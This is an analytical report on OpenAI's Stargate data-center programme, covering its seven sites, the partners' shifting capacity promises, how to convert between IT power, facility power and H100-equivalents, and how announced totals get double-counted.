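# Tracking how much of OpenAI's Stargate data-center capacity has been delivered

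## What Stargate is, who builds it and what was promised

Stargate is OpenAI's programme of very large data centers in the United States. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses them to train its AI models and run them for users. Each site has one or more very large buildings full of specialised chips. Companies usually state a site's size in units of electrical power, because the power supply limits how many chips it can run. OpenAI launched the programme in January 2025 with Oracle, an American software and cloud company, and SoftBank, a Japanese investment group. By the end of October 2025 the partners had named seven sites: Abilene, Shackelford County and Milam County in Texas, Doña Ana County in New Mexico, Port Washington in Wisconsin, Saline Township in Michigan and Lordstown in Ohio. Abilene was the first site, and OpenAI was running early work on chips there by July 2025.

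Stargate is usually described with two figures, $500 billion and 10 gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is enough for roughly 750,000 US homes at any given moment, according to Energy Connects' *OpenAI, SoftBank Invest $1 Billion in Stargate Partner SB Energy* (2026). It is harder to establish what the partners promised to do with the 10 GW, because the wording changed between announcements.

### The promises of 2025

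President Trump introduced Stargate at the White House on 21 January 2025, with the heads of OpenAI and SoftBank and Oracle's chairman beside him. Just Security reported that he called it "a new American company". OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), published the same day, says that Stargate "intends to invest $500 billion over the next four years" and will begin deploying $100 billion "immediately". SoftBank took responsibility for finances and OpenAI for operations. SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX were to supply the first equity.

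That text contains no figure in gigawatts. In July, OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025) described the January commitment as $500 billion "into 10 gigawatts of AI infrastructure in the U.S.", still over four years. It mainly announced an agreement with Oracle to develop 4.5 GW of additional capacity, but gave no price or sites. OpenAI nevertheless counted this capacity together with Abilene as "over 5 gigawatts" "under development".

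Two months later the same agreement had become one for "up to 4.5 gigawatts", worth more than $300 billion over five years. The figure turned into a ceiling at the moment it acquired a price. This was in the joint announcement of 23 September 2025, in which OpenAI (2025) and its partners presented five new sites and made several separate claims:

- Three sites with Oracle, together with a "potential expansion" of 600 megawatts (MW) near Abilene, "can deliver over 5.5 gigawatts".
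- Two sites with SoftBank "can scale to 1.5 gigawatts over the next 18 months", which means by late March 2027.
- The new sites, Abilene and existing projects with CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, bring Stargate to "nearly 7 gigawatts of planned capacity" and over $400 billion of investment in three years.
- All this puts the partners "on a clear path to securing" the full $500 billion and 10 GW by the end of 2025.

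"Can deliver" and "can scale to" describe a site's potential capacity. "Securing" refers to agreements, and a clear path to securing something comes before a signed agreement. Only Abilene was "already up and running", and in July OpenAI had applied that phrase to "parts of the facility". SoftBank Group's *OpenAI, Oracle, and SoftBank expand Stargate* (2025), the copy of the release on SoftBank's website, carries a notice that it may contain forward-looking statements and that actual results may differ materially.

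The September figures are also inconsistent. The first two claims add up to 7 GW or more, but the total of "nearly 7" is supposed to include Abilene and the CoreWeave projects as well. The partners gave no breakdown that would explain the difference. They also did not say whether they were measuring the power of the computers alone or of the whole campus, which can change a figure by 40%.

On October 22, the partners identified the unnamed Midwestern site as Port Washington, north of Milwaukee. DigitalBridge's *OpenAI, Oracle and Vantage Data Centers Announce Stargate Data Center Site* (2025) describes a plan for four data centers there with "close to a gigawatt" of capacity, to be completed in 2028. On October 30, OpenAI's *Expanding Stargate to Michigan* (2025) added a site in Saline Township and raised the total to "over 8 gigawatts of planned capacity" and more than $450 billion. Both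 campuses are part of the 4.5 GW agreement from July, so adding their capacity to that figure would count it twice.

### Who does what at a site

OpenAI owns neither the buildings nor the chips at the Oracle sites, which make up most of the programme. Abilene shows the usual arrangement. Crusoe, a company that builds AI infrastructure, constructed the campus. Cliffipedia's encyclopedia entry *Stargate LLC* says Crusoe did so through a joint venture with two investors, Blue Owl Capital and Primary Digital Infrastructure, and that JPMorgan Chase agreed in May 2025 to lend $2.3 billion for the project. Oracle leases the finished buildings and fills them with its own chips, which OpenAI pays to use as a cloud service.

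The other Oracle sites follow the same pattern with different developers. Vantage Data Centers, whose largest North American investors are DigitalBridge and Silver Lake, is building both Shackelford County and Port Washington. STACK Infrastructure is the developer in Doña Ana County, and Related Digital is the developer in Saline Township. *Related Digital's Michigan Facility to be Part of OpenAI's Stargate* (Oladimeji, 2025) quotes Related Digital's chairman as saying the firm was developing the project "exclusively for Oracle". He doesn't mention OpenAI in that phrase, although every chip on the campus is meant for its use.

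The companies involved divide the work by type of cost. A new data center is worth roughly $50 billion, of which about $15 billion goes on land, buildings and standard equipment, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI ramps up $500bn Stargate AI buildout despite investor concerns* (2025), a Reuters report. Most of the rest goes on chips. A developer can borrow against a building with a long lease, much like other commercial property. Chips are harder to finance because they are scarce and nobody knows how long they will keep their value. At the Oracle sites, Oracle has to finance them.

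The developer first hands a completed building to Oracle, and Oracle later hands working computers to OpenAI. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) notes that Vantage's date of late 2026 for its first building in Shackelford County refers to the handover to Oracle. Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks AI data centers through satellite images, permits and company statements, and much of what outsiders know about progress at these sites comes from its work.

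Oracle is not involved at the SoftBank sites. The terms are clearer for Milam County, where SB Energy, a SoftBank company, builds and operates the campus. OpenAI (2026) announced in January 2026 that it had signed the 1.2 GW lease itself. OpenAI and SoftBank also each invested $500 million in SB Energy, so OpenAI partly owns its landlord. According to Tom's Hardware's *Stargate AI data centers for OpenAI reportedly delayed by squabbles between partners*, the partners disputed control for months before agreeing that SoftBank would own and develop the site while OpenAI controlled the design and took a long lease.

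Ownership of the chips at Milam County is less certain. In April 2026 Epoch AI expected SoftBank to own them, based on 2025 announcements. SB Energy's later filing for a stock-market listing suggests otherwise. According to Quartr's summary of the filing, customers provide the servers and chips, and the prospectus text reproduced by Renaissance Capital names OpenAI as the customer at Milam County. The filing is more recent and closer to the contract, so the better assumption is that OpenAI must obtain the chips itself, whether it buys or leases them. This matters for a count of capacity because SB Energy could finish a building on time and OpenAI could still have no chips to put in it.

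Lordstown is mainly a factory, run by SoftBank and the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn, that makes AI servers and data-center equipment. Epoch AI expects only a small data center there.

### From watts to H100-equivalents

A watt measures how fast equipment uses energy. A megawatt is a million watts, and a gigawatt is a thousand megawatts. A data center's stated capacity is the most power the site can draw at one time. Epoch AI estimates that average use is typically 60–80% of capacity.

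A data center's capacity also depends on whether it is measured as IT power or facility power. IT power is the power available to the servers, the network that links them, and storage. Facility power is the power the whole campus needs, including the IT equipment, cooling, lighting and losses in transformers and power supplies. The ratio of facility power to IT power is called power usage effectiveness, or PUE. Operators usually quote the average PUE over a year, but the peak is the relevant figure for capacity. It tends to be somewhat higher because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses a default peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

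Crusoe has disclosed more about the Abilene campus than developers usually do, which makes it a good worked example. The campus has eight buildings with 103 MW of IT power each, or 824 MW in total. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives the same total for 1 November 2026, which includes an estimate for the last two buildings. Epoch AI compared six sources for facility power, including the substations, cooling equipment and gas turbines. The results ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW, which comes to 1,176 MW, or about 1.2 GW, for all eight. The implied peak PUE is 147 ÷ 103, or 1.43, close to the default.

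Abilene's computing capacity can be estimated from its number of chips. Crusoe disclosed 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips per building, or 400,000 across the campus. To compare sites that use different chips, Epoch AI converts their capacity into H100-equivalents. The H100 is an older Nvidia chip that can perform at most about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, the low-precision format that most large training runs now use. Abilene's chips can together perform about 2.02 × 10²¹ such operations per second, the equivalent of about 1.02 million H100s. Each Blackwell chip is therefore equivalent to roughly two and a half H100s.

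| Abilene | One building | Eight buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell chips | 50,000 | 400,000 |
| IT power | 103 MW | 824 MW |
| Facility power | 147 MW | 1,176 MW |
| H100-equivalents | about 127,000 | about 1,019,000 |

At 103 MW for 50,000 chips, each chip accounts for 2,060 watts of IT power, of which the chip itself needs only about 1,180. According to Epoch AI's breakdown, the other parts of a server raise the power per chip by a factor of 1.53, and the equipment between servers raises it by a further factor of 1.14. Cooling and losses bring the total to about 2,940 watts per chip, two and a half times what the chip itself uses.

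Newer chips, however, do more computing per megawatt. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* projects 3.6 million H100-equivalents from 1,400 MW of IT power, about twice as many per megawatt as at Abilene. Gigawatts are the right unit for checking a promise made in gigawatts, but they understate how much computing the later sites will add.

H100-equivalents have a weakness of their own. They describe theoretical peak speed, and real workloads run below it.

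### What the name covers

The company announced at the White House was slow to take shape. Oracle's chief executive, Safra Catz, told investors in June 2025 that Stargate was not yet formed, The Decoder reported the following month. By then the venture had closed no data-center deals and had cut its near-term plan to one small data center by the end of the year, according to Bisnow's *OpenAI Closing Data Center Deals Without Stargate Partner SoftBank*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal. SoftBank held the Stargate trademark, but OpenAI was already using the name for campuses in Abilene and Denton, Texas, that did not involve SoftBank.

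OpenAI then widened its definition of Stargate. In the July 2025 announcement, it described Stargate as its "overarching AI infrastructure platform" that included its partnerships with Oracle, SoftBank and CoreWeave. By September, executives were telling Reuters that Stargate involved almost all of OpenAI's work on AI chips and data centers, including projects that had begun months before the January launch. It was still unclear whether Stargate included Microsoft, OpenAI's longest-standing supplier of computing. OpenAI had written in July that Microsoft would provide cloud services "including through Stargate", but the executives said in September that Stargate's projects would not include Microsoft.

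By April 2026, OpenAI had "in practice" abandoned the joint venture for separate deals with Oracle and others, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers*, and OpenAI called Stargate an "umbrella for our compute strategy". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) calls it a "catchall brand".

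The promise changed along with the name. The original plan was to invest $500 billion. In *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI described its January 2025 commitment as "securing 10GW of AI infrastructure" in the United States by 2029, and said it had already passed that mark. Bloomberg Law took this to mean signed contracts. OpenAI could meet the new target by signing agreements with any supplier, before anyone had built most of the capacity.

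The wider use of the name Stargate makes it unclear which projects to count when tracking delivery. OpenAI has since taken on projects well beyond the seven sites. *OpenAI is spending $30 billion* (Collins, 2026) reports a 3.2 GW data center in Georgia. In August 2026, OpenAI agreed to lease about 8 GW of IT power from SB Energy at the PORTS-Pike campus in southern Ohio, with construction running to 2032 (OpenAI, 2026). The word Stargate does not appear in that announcement, though SB Energy is also the landlord at Milam County. Epoch AI puts the seven sites' combined facility power at just over 9 GW. Adding PORTS-Pike, converted to facility power, would more than double that total and cut the share delivered by more than half.

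The seven sites are the safest basis for a count because the list does not grow whenever OpenAI signs another lease. The partners had named all seven by October 2025, when they were still presenting each new site as progress towards the 10 GW. Georgia and PORTS-Pike belong on a separate line, and computing capacity that OpenAI rents elsewhere should not count as delivery at the seven sites.

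## Deciding what counts as a delivered gigawatt

Even with a list of seven sites, tracking delivered capacity requires deciding when to count it. Capacity passes through about nine stages between a press release and a chip doing useful work. Companies use words such as "secured", "operational" and "delivered" for different stages, so two figures for the same site can both be correct yet differ by a factor of ten.

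### From announcement to steady use

The stages usually come in this order:

| Stage | Test | Evidence | Usual wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | A company has named a site or deal and its size | Press release | No standard wait; some capacity gets no further |
| Contracted | The parties have signed a lease or cloud contract | Company statements, suppliers' stock-market filings | No standard wait; construction sometimes starts first |
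| Financed | Lenders and investors have committed money for the building and the chips | Loan announcements, stock-market filings | No standard wait |
| Under construction | Crews have started clearing land | Satellite images, permits | One to 3.6 years until operation |
| Building handed over | The tenant has received a finished building | State construction filings, developer's statements | About six months until full operation |
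| Energized | The building has live power for its computing equipment | Developer's statements, a finished substation, thermal images | Three to six months until full operation, at Abilene |
| Chips installed | The racks are in place and connected | Chip owner's statements | Short, once testing is complete |
| Delivered | OpenAI has installed chips that are ready to use | Chip owner's or OpenAI's statements | None, unless equipment fails |
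| In steady use | OpenAI's work runs for months without long outages | Models trained at the site, reports of outages | |

Some capacity never gets past the first stage. In September 2025 the partners counted a possible 600 MW expansion near Abilene towards their total, but Oracle and OpenAI never finalized the lease, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI scrap planned 600MW Abilene expansion*. Microsoft has since partnered with Crusoe for a 900 MW site next door, Epoch AI notes. The extra data center will probably still be built, but OpenAI won't use it.

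A signed contract is better evidence, though its strength depends on terms that outsiders mostly can't see. OpenAI has disclosed some terms of its August 2026 lease in southern Ohio. It will start paying "only as completed capacity becomes available for lease", and development depends on infrastructure, permits, environmental reviews and financing. The first 800 MW should arrive in 2028, at least 16 months after the announcement.

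Most of OpenAI's other contracts are harder to judge. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI Compute Contracts* (2026), from a small tracker of such deals, lists $730.4 billion of contracts for OpenAI, most of them without disclosed cancellation terms. The total counts contracts at face value, including "up to" amounts. OpenAI has no public filing, but Anthropic had to describe its contracts when it went public, which allowed the tracker to mark $441.7 billion of Anthropic's $671.5 billion as non-cancelable.

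Financing has to cover the chips as well as the building. Epoch AI's cost model assumes $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for the building, land and utility works. A developer's construction loan therefore covers less than a third of the cost of a working gigawatt. According to the Russian trade report *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* (ServerNews, 2026), Oracle announced in November 2026 that it had fully funded its current investment cycle, partly with money from its suppliers. That is good evidence that Oracle has the money as a company, but it doesn't show which campus has its chips paid for.

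Once construction starts, outsiders can check progress using satellite images. Free images show cleared land and new roofs, and sharper commercial images show cooling equipment. Construction sometimes starts before the paperwork is finished or the site is announced. Crews began clearing land in Shackelford County around 1 August 2025, seven weeks before the partners named the site.

Epoch AI found that large data centers take between just over a year and about 3.6 years from the start of construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest ones take less than two years. Abilene's first building took about 16 months. Starting construction doesn't guarantee delivery; in January 2025, for example, Microsoft paused work on the second phase of its Fairwater campus in Wisconsin.

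In Texas, the most useful source for when a building will be finished is the expected completion date in the developer's filing with the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation. The filing for the first building in Shackelford County lists 15 February 2027. Epoch AI adds six months for installing equipment and commissioning (testing power and cooling before normal use), so it expects full operation on 15 August 2027.

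Epoch AI also has a 150-day rule that is easy to confuse with this. In its comparison of construction speeds, it allows 150 days between a finished roof and the first sign of live power or operation, and longer if the cooling or power equipment is still missing. The 150 days don't apply to a state completion date, because a roof is finished well before the building is complete, and first power comes before full operation.

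A developer can hand over a building, and the building can have live power, before its computers are running. Crusoe (2025) announced on 30 September 2025 that the first two Abilene buildings had been energized within a year of the June 2024 construction start. The *Oracle OAI Data Center Fact Sheet* (Office of Rep. Arrington, 2025), from the same month, described only one building as "up and running". Epoch AI dates full operation of the first building to late September and of the second to late December, three to six months after they had power. Some companies call a site "operational" once it draws power and others wait until the computers are online, so the word alone doesn't show which stage a site has reached.

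Sites with on-site power also need a permit for their generators. On 19 November 2026, VoltaGrid, the power supplier for the Shackelford County campus, received a Texas permit for 620 gas engines totaling 2,582 MW (Thomas, 2026, *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*). Its earlier permit covered only 709 MW, less than half of what the campus needs. The new permit removes an obstacle but doesn't show that any building has power.

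Chips are the hardest part to verify from outside. Satellite images can't show what is under a roof, so Epoch AI estimates a building's IT power from its cooling equipment. It expects such estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Even a perfect estimate would give only the number of chips the building could support. To learn how many chips are installed, outsiders need a statement from the company that owns or uses them.

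On 10 September 2026, Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, told investors that six of Abilene's eight buildings, or 618 MW, had "now been delivered to the customer", according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*. Epoch AI assumes this means the chips are installed and ready to use, because Oracle supplies the chips and doesn't run the buildings.

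Oracle's chip numbers support that reading because they match its count of buildings. Magouyrk said that Oracle delivered 131,000 chips at Abilene in the quarter from June to August, 1.9 times as many as in the quarter before. That implies about 69,000 chips in the earlier quarter and about 200,000 over the two quarters, which is the number needed for four buildings with 50,000 chips each. Two buildings were already running.

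Magouyrk also gave a larger figure of 850 MW delivered since the end of May, but it covers all of Oracle's AI customers, so it can't be used to measure what Stargate has received.

"Delivered" has a different meaning for a landlord. According to OpenAI's Ohio announcement, SB Energy will build the data center and deliver "capacity over time", which means buildings with power and cooling. SB Energy is also the landlord in Milam County, where Epoch AI lists SoftBank as the owner of the chips but SB Energy's stock-market filing suggests OpenAI owns them. If SB Energy announces a delivery there, it may only have handed over the building, which may still be empty.

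Even delivered capacity can stop working. During its first winter, Abilene went offline for days at a time because of problems with power and cooling equipment, according to The Information, as cited in Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More Than Its Competitors'*. But OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 at Abilene, and Magouyrk said it trained GPT-6 Astra there too, so the site has supported long and demanding work. Oracle reported that 97.9% of its AI chips were in use in the June to August quarter, but that figure covers the whole company, and a customer can rent a chip without keeping it busy. Evidence of steady use is too patchy to base a count on, but the reported outages are a reason to treat delivered capacity as an upper limit on what OpenAI can use on a given day.

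### The 10 GW claim of April 2026

OpenAI wrote on 29 April 2026 that it had "already surpassed" its 2029 goal of securing 10 GW, with more than 3 GW added in the previous 90 days. That is too fast for finished data centers, which take even the fastest builders more than a year, so OpenAI is counting contracted capacity. Bloomberg Law also reads the 10 GW as signed contracts. The figure covers more than the seven sites, too. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal years ahead of schedule* attributes 2 GW of the recent additions to Amazon, which neither develops nor supplies chips to any of those sites.

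One week earlier, Oracle had posted that "200MW is already operational" at Abilene, the only one of the seven sites running. That is 2% of 10 GW, or about 3% after conversion to facility power. These percentages cover only Stargate. OpenAI put its total compute in 2025 at about 1.9 GW, most of it rented outside Stargate.

Oracle's post also corrected the best outside estimate. On 17 April Epoch AI had put Abilene's operating capacity at 0.6 GW of facility power. It believed four buildings were running, because the third and fourth had looked complete from the outside in a March satellite image. After the post, Epoch AI halved its estimate to 0.3 GW, and its *Changelog* moved the expected date for 0.6 GW by almost two months, from 1 April to late May.

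There is a good case for counting contracts, as OpenAI does. The partners had already used the word "securing" in September 2025, so OpenAI didn't invent it in April to make a missed target look like a success. OpenAI can decide which contracts to sign, while developers, utilities and chip suppliers control most of what happens afterwards. It also has to sign years before it needs the computers. A count of running capacity in April 2026 would have shown zero for six sites under construction and been a poor guide to how much OpenAI might have in 2028.

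"Ahead of schedule" is more doubtful because it depends on the schedule. The partners' September 2025 announcement pointed to the end of that year. If OpenAI signed three of its ten gigawatts in the 90 days before 29 April, as The Decoder's account implies, it had about seven at the end of January 2026. On that account, OpenAI missed the end-of-2025 target by a few months, though it was still years ahead of the 2029 deadline.

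The case for counting only running capacity is stronger when the question is how much has been delivered. OpenAI can't train models on capacity that isn't running yet, and in the April statement it wrote that "what matters is capacity coming online at scale, on time". Companies can also sign contracts much faster than they can build data centers, especially when the tenant owes nothing until a building is ready, as in Ohio.

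The gap between signed and running capacity is wide even at established suppliers. CoreWeave reported 1.5 GW of active power and about 3.7 GW of contracted power in its second-quarter results for 2026. At the end of August 2026, Oracle had $664 billion of remaining performance obligations, the value of signed contracts it has not yet recognised as revenue. At that quarter's revenue of $19.3 billion, Oracle would need more than eight years to recognise that amount.

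CoreWeave's results show that a company can publish both contracted and running capacity. OpenAI's April statement gave only contracted capacity. The statement is credible as a claim about contracts, but it isn't evidence that any particular gigawatt was running.

### Seven sites or all of OpenAI's computing

There is a case for counting everything OpenAI rents. Its researchers and users don't care whether a chip sits at a Stargate site, and the company moves its plans between locations. When it gave up the Abilene expansion, it decided to direct the capacity elsewhere, but a count of the seven sites would show only a loss. *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) reported that OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to rent 457 MW of capacity with AMD chips from the cloud company TensorWave for six years. A seven-site count would exclude those chips, even though they will be useful to OpenAI.

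Outsiders can't check such a total building by building, because cloud companies often keep secret which customer uses which data center, and several customers may share one. Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. Much of the capacity OpenAI rents could be missing from that database.

Counting capacity beyond the seven sites would also make delays hard to see, because the share delivered could fall whenever OpenAI signed a large lease, even in a month when Oracle handed over a building. The seven sites are the better measure of whether Stargate is being delivered as promised, although OpenAI's total computing is more useful for forecasting which models it can train.

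### IT power or facility power

Facility power is the natural unit for planning power plants or comparing a campus with a city, and Epoch AI uses it in its table of the seven sites. IT power is closer to what OpenAI receives, and inefficient cooling doesn't increase it. With Epoch AI's default ratios, the same servers drawing 1 GW of IT power would count as 1.2 GW of facility power in a Google data center and 1.4 GW at a typical Stargate site.

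Companies and reporters often give gigawatt figures without saying whether they mean IT power or facility power. The Ohio lease is for about 8 GW of IT power, or about 11 GW of facility power at the usual ratio of 1.4. The headline of Deutscher (2026), *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*, matches neither figure. The 10 GW in the article refers to new energy infrastructure for the site.

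The capacity of the Shackelford County site can be given as 1.4 GW of IT power, about 2 GW of facility power or 2.6 GW of permitted gas engines, which presumably include spares.

It is unclear whether OpenAI's announced 1.2 GW lease in Milam County refers to facility power or IT power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* lists 857 MW of IT power, which is 1,200 MW divided by 1.4, so Epoch AI evidently took the announced figure to be facility power. If the figure is IT power, as in Ohio, the site will hold 40% more computing equipment than Epoch AI expects.

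The choice of unit barely changes the share delivered as long as delivered and total capacity use the same one, but mixing units can distort the share substantially. For example, dividing Oracle's 618 MW of IT power by Abilene's often-quoted 1.2 GW gives 52%, although Oracle had delivered six of eight buildings, or 75%.

Stargate capacity, measured in IT power, counts as delivered once chips are installed and ready for OpenAI to use at one of the seven sites, and OpenAI or the chips' owner has confirmed it. Oracle's 618 MW meets this definition. The last two Abilene buildings, which Epoch AI estimates were operating by 1 November 2026, belong in a separate column for estimates until Oracle or OpenAI confirms them.

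The partners never specified whether the 10 GW pledge refers to facility power or IT power. If it means facility power, delivered IT capacity has to be multiplied by 1.43 at Abilene, and by 1.4 at sites without better data, before it is compared with the pledge. Oracle's 618 MW then becomes about 880 MW. If the pledge means IT power, no conversion is needed and the share delivered is smaller.

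## Adding up the announced capacity

At full size, the seven Stargate sites add up to about 6.7 GW of IT power, or 9.3 GW of facility power, plus a small and uncertain amount at Lordstown. OpenAI's main announcements don't break the total down by site. The partners gave combined figures for groups of sites, developers described their own campuses, and the units varied between statements.

### The seven sites

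The IT power figures in this table come from Epoch AI's pages on the individual sites, last updated between May and November 2026. The facility power figures come from its April 2026 report. For Lordstown, the IT figure is the April facility figure divided by 1.4.

| Site | Named as a Stargate site | Figure as announced | What the figure measures | IT power | Facility power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
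| Abilene, Texas | January 2025 | About 1.2 GW | Facility power | 824 MW | 1.2 GW |
| Shackelford County, Texas | September 2025 | 1.4 GW | IT power | 1,400 MW | 2.0 GW |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | September 2025 | Up to 2.45 GW | Generating capacity | 1,750 MW | 2.2 GW |
| Milam County, Texas | September 2025 | 1.2 GW | Not stated; Epoch AI treats it as facility power | 857 MW | 1.2 GW |
| Lordstown, Ohio | September 2025 | Part of 1.5 GW shared with Milam County | Not stated | Under 0.2 GW | Under 0.3 GW |
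| Port Washington, Wisconsin | October 2025 | "Close to a gigawatt" | Not stated; probably IT power | 902 MW | 1.3 GW |
| Saline Township, Michigan | October 2025 | Part of "over 8 gigawatts" for all of Stargate | Not stated | 988 MW | 1.4 GW |
| Total without Lordstown | | | | 6.7 GW | 9.3 GW |

Abilene's figures are the firmest, because Crusoe disclosed the power of each building. Shackelford County's are nearly as firm. Vantage reports 1.4 GW of IT power there, which Epoch AI divides into ten buildings of 140 MW each. Epoch AI then adds about 40% to estimate facility power, because Texas summers are hot and the campus will use closed-loop cooling, which reuses water but takes more electricity than letting it evaporate.

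Doña Ana County is the largest site, and its capacity is the least certain. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* gives up to 2.45 GW for the fuel cells that will generate the campus's electricity and 1,750 MW for its IT power. The second figure is exactly the first divided by 1.4, which is probably how Epoch AI derived it. If so, Epoch AI assumed that the campus will run every fuel cell at full output. On-site power plants usually keep some equipment in reserve, as the one at Shackelford County apparently will. At the same ratio, Epoch AI's April figure of 2.2 GW of facility power would give about 1,570 MW of IT power. The difference of 180 MW is more than the capacity of one building at Shackelford County.

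The partners said in September 2025 that Milam County and Lordstown could reach 1.5 GW together. OpenAI later leased 1.2 GW at Milam County, which leaves at most 0.3 GW for Lordstown. Even that may be too high, because a satellite image from February 2026 showed some cleared land at Lordstown but no large data center under construction, and the community has banned future data centers.

The "close to a gigawatt" figure for Port Washington fits the 902 MW of IT power in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Wisconsin* better than the 1.3 GW of facility power in the April report. Verdict described the figure as "AI compute capacity", which also suggests IT power. For Saline Township, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Michigan* lists 988 MW of IT power, and multiplying by 1.4 gives the 1.4 GW of facility power in the table.

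Epoch AI compares the seven sites' combined facility power to the peak demand of New York City. It has published pages for six of the sites, all but Lordstown, and the computing capacity listed there totals about 17.8 million H100-equivalents. That is close to the roughly 20 million it estimates for all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2025. Its cost estimates for the six sites total about $255 billion, roughly half of the $500 billion that the partners promised.

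Even at full size, the seven sites fall short of the 10 GW pledge. The gap is 0.4 to 0.7 GW if the pledge refers to facility power, depending on how much SoftBank builds at Lordstown, and more than 3 GW if it refers to IT power. OpenAI therefore needed capacity from elsewhere, such as Amazon's 2 GW, to pass 10 GW in April 2026.

### How totals become inflated

The 4.5 GW Oracle agreement of July 2025 already covers Shackelford County, Doña Ana County, Port Washington and Saline Township, so the easiest mistake is to count it in addition to those sites. Oracle wrote in March 2026 that leasing for the 4.5 GW was "completed", according to Tom's Hardware. Adding the agreement to the 9.3 GW at the sites gives 13.8 GW, almost half too high.

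The four sites together have about 5.0 GW of IT power and 6.9 GW of facility power. The IT figure is closer to the 4.5 GW in the agreement, so the companies may have been counting IT power. The remaining difference of about 0.5 GW may be because Epoch AI's figure for New Mexico is too high, or because the campuses have room for more than Oracle has promised OpenAI.

The partners' September 2025 figure of "over 5.5 gigawatts" is harder to explain. OpenAI applied it to Shackelford County, Doña Ana County, Port Washington and the possible 600 MW expansion near Abilene. With Epoch AI's current estimates for the three campuses, the sum is about 4.7 GW using IT power and 6.1 GW using facility power, and the announced figure lies between them. The partners may have added IT power for some sites to facility power for others, or the plans for one of the campuses may have changed.

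Mixed units also affect lists compiled by outsiders. Converge Digest's *OpenAI Infrastructure Tracker* lists Abilene's facility power (about 1.2 GW) and Shackelford County's IT power (1.4 GW) in the same column. Adding them gives 2.6 GW, but the correct total is 2.2 GW of IT power or 3.2 GW of facility power. The column also makes Shackelford County look only a sixth larger than Abilene, although it will have 70% more IT power.

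Mistaking generating capacity for computing capacity causes a similar error. Counting all 2.45 GW of New Mexico's fuel cells would overstate the capacity of the data center's computing equipment by 700 MW, more than half of Abilene's capacity.

The largest errors come from chip-supply deals. OpenAI has agreements with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, and all three companies describe the chips they will supply in gigawatts, meaning the power of the data centers the chips could fill. The Nvidia deal is for 10 GW and the AMD deal is for 6 GW, but neither figure comes with a list of sites. Some of the buildings that will hold these chips are probably on the list already. For example, OpenAI says the first phase of the Nvidia deal will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, and Epoch AI expects Rubin chips at Shackelford County. The same megawatt there could be counted three times, as part of the campus, the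 Oracle agreement and the Nvidia deal.

Adding the Oracle, Nvidia and AMD agreements to the capacity of the seven sites would give nearly 30 GW, more than three times what the sites can hold. The same mistake on a smaller scale may explain the 20 GW of data-center capacity in *OpenAI On the Road to Trillion-Dollar Spending*, an article on the Oracle, SoftBank and Nvidia announcements of September 2025. The obvious way to reach 20 GW is to add Nvidia's 10 GW to Stargate's 10 GW.

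Chip deals still show how much equipment OpenAI expects to need, and part of it will go to sites that nobody has announced yet. It is hard to work out which part. The TensorWave contract of November 2026 illustrates this, since it involves both a cloud company and AMD chips. Nexithon Technologies' *TensorWave's 457 MW Is About 8% of the OpenAI-AMD Plan* (2026) reports that TensorWave itself compares the 457 MW to AMD's 6 GW. But the companies haven't disclosed the sites, or whether the capacity counts towards the 6 GW. TensorWave has 35 MW installed today, so most of the capacity it has promised OpenAI doesn't exist yet.

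### Capacity that OpenAI has dropped or paused

Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* reported on 7 March 2026 that the two companies had dropped the expansion near Abilene after long negotiations over financing and OpenAI's changing needs. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said Meta was considering leasing the site from Crusoe instead, with help from Nvidia.

Oracle responded two days later that reports about Abilene were "false and incorrect", and that it and Crusoe were working "in lockstep". Tom's Hardware pointed out that the response didn't address whether the expansion lease had fallen through. Later events support Bloomberg's account. On 27 March, Crusoe announced that Microsoft would take the project, which OpenAI had "declined to pursue", according to the Associated Press (O'Brien, 2026).

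The size of the lost capacity is less clear. OpenAI and its partners put it at 600 MW. Three days before Crusoe's announcement, *OpenAI, Oracle Cloud stop expanding further on Stargate data centre* (Shih, 2026) put Microsoft's reported lease at 700 MW. According to w.media's *Microsoft to add 900 MW to AI campus in Abilene, Texas* (2026), the final announcement was for 900 MW in two buildings with their own power plant, which brings the whole Abilene complex to 2.1 GW. Much of the difference could arise because some figures measure IT power and others facility power. At Abilene's ratio between the two, 600 MW of IT power would need about 860 MW of facility power. Microsoft may also have ordered a larger project than OpenAI had planned.

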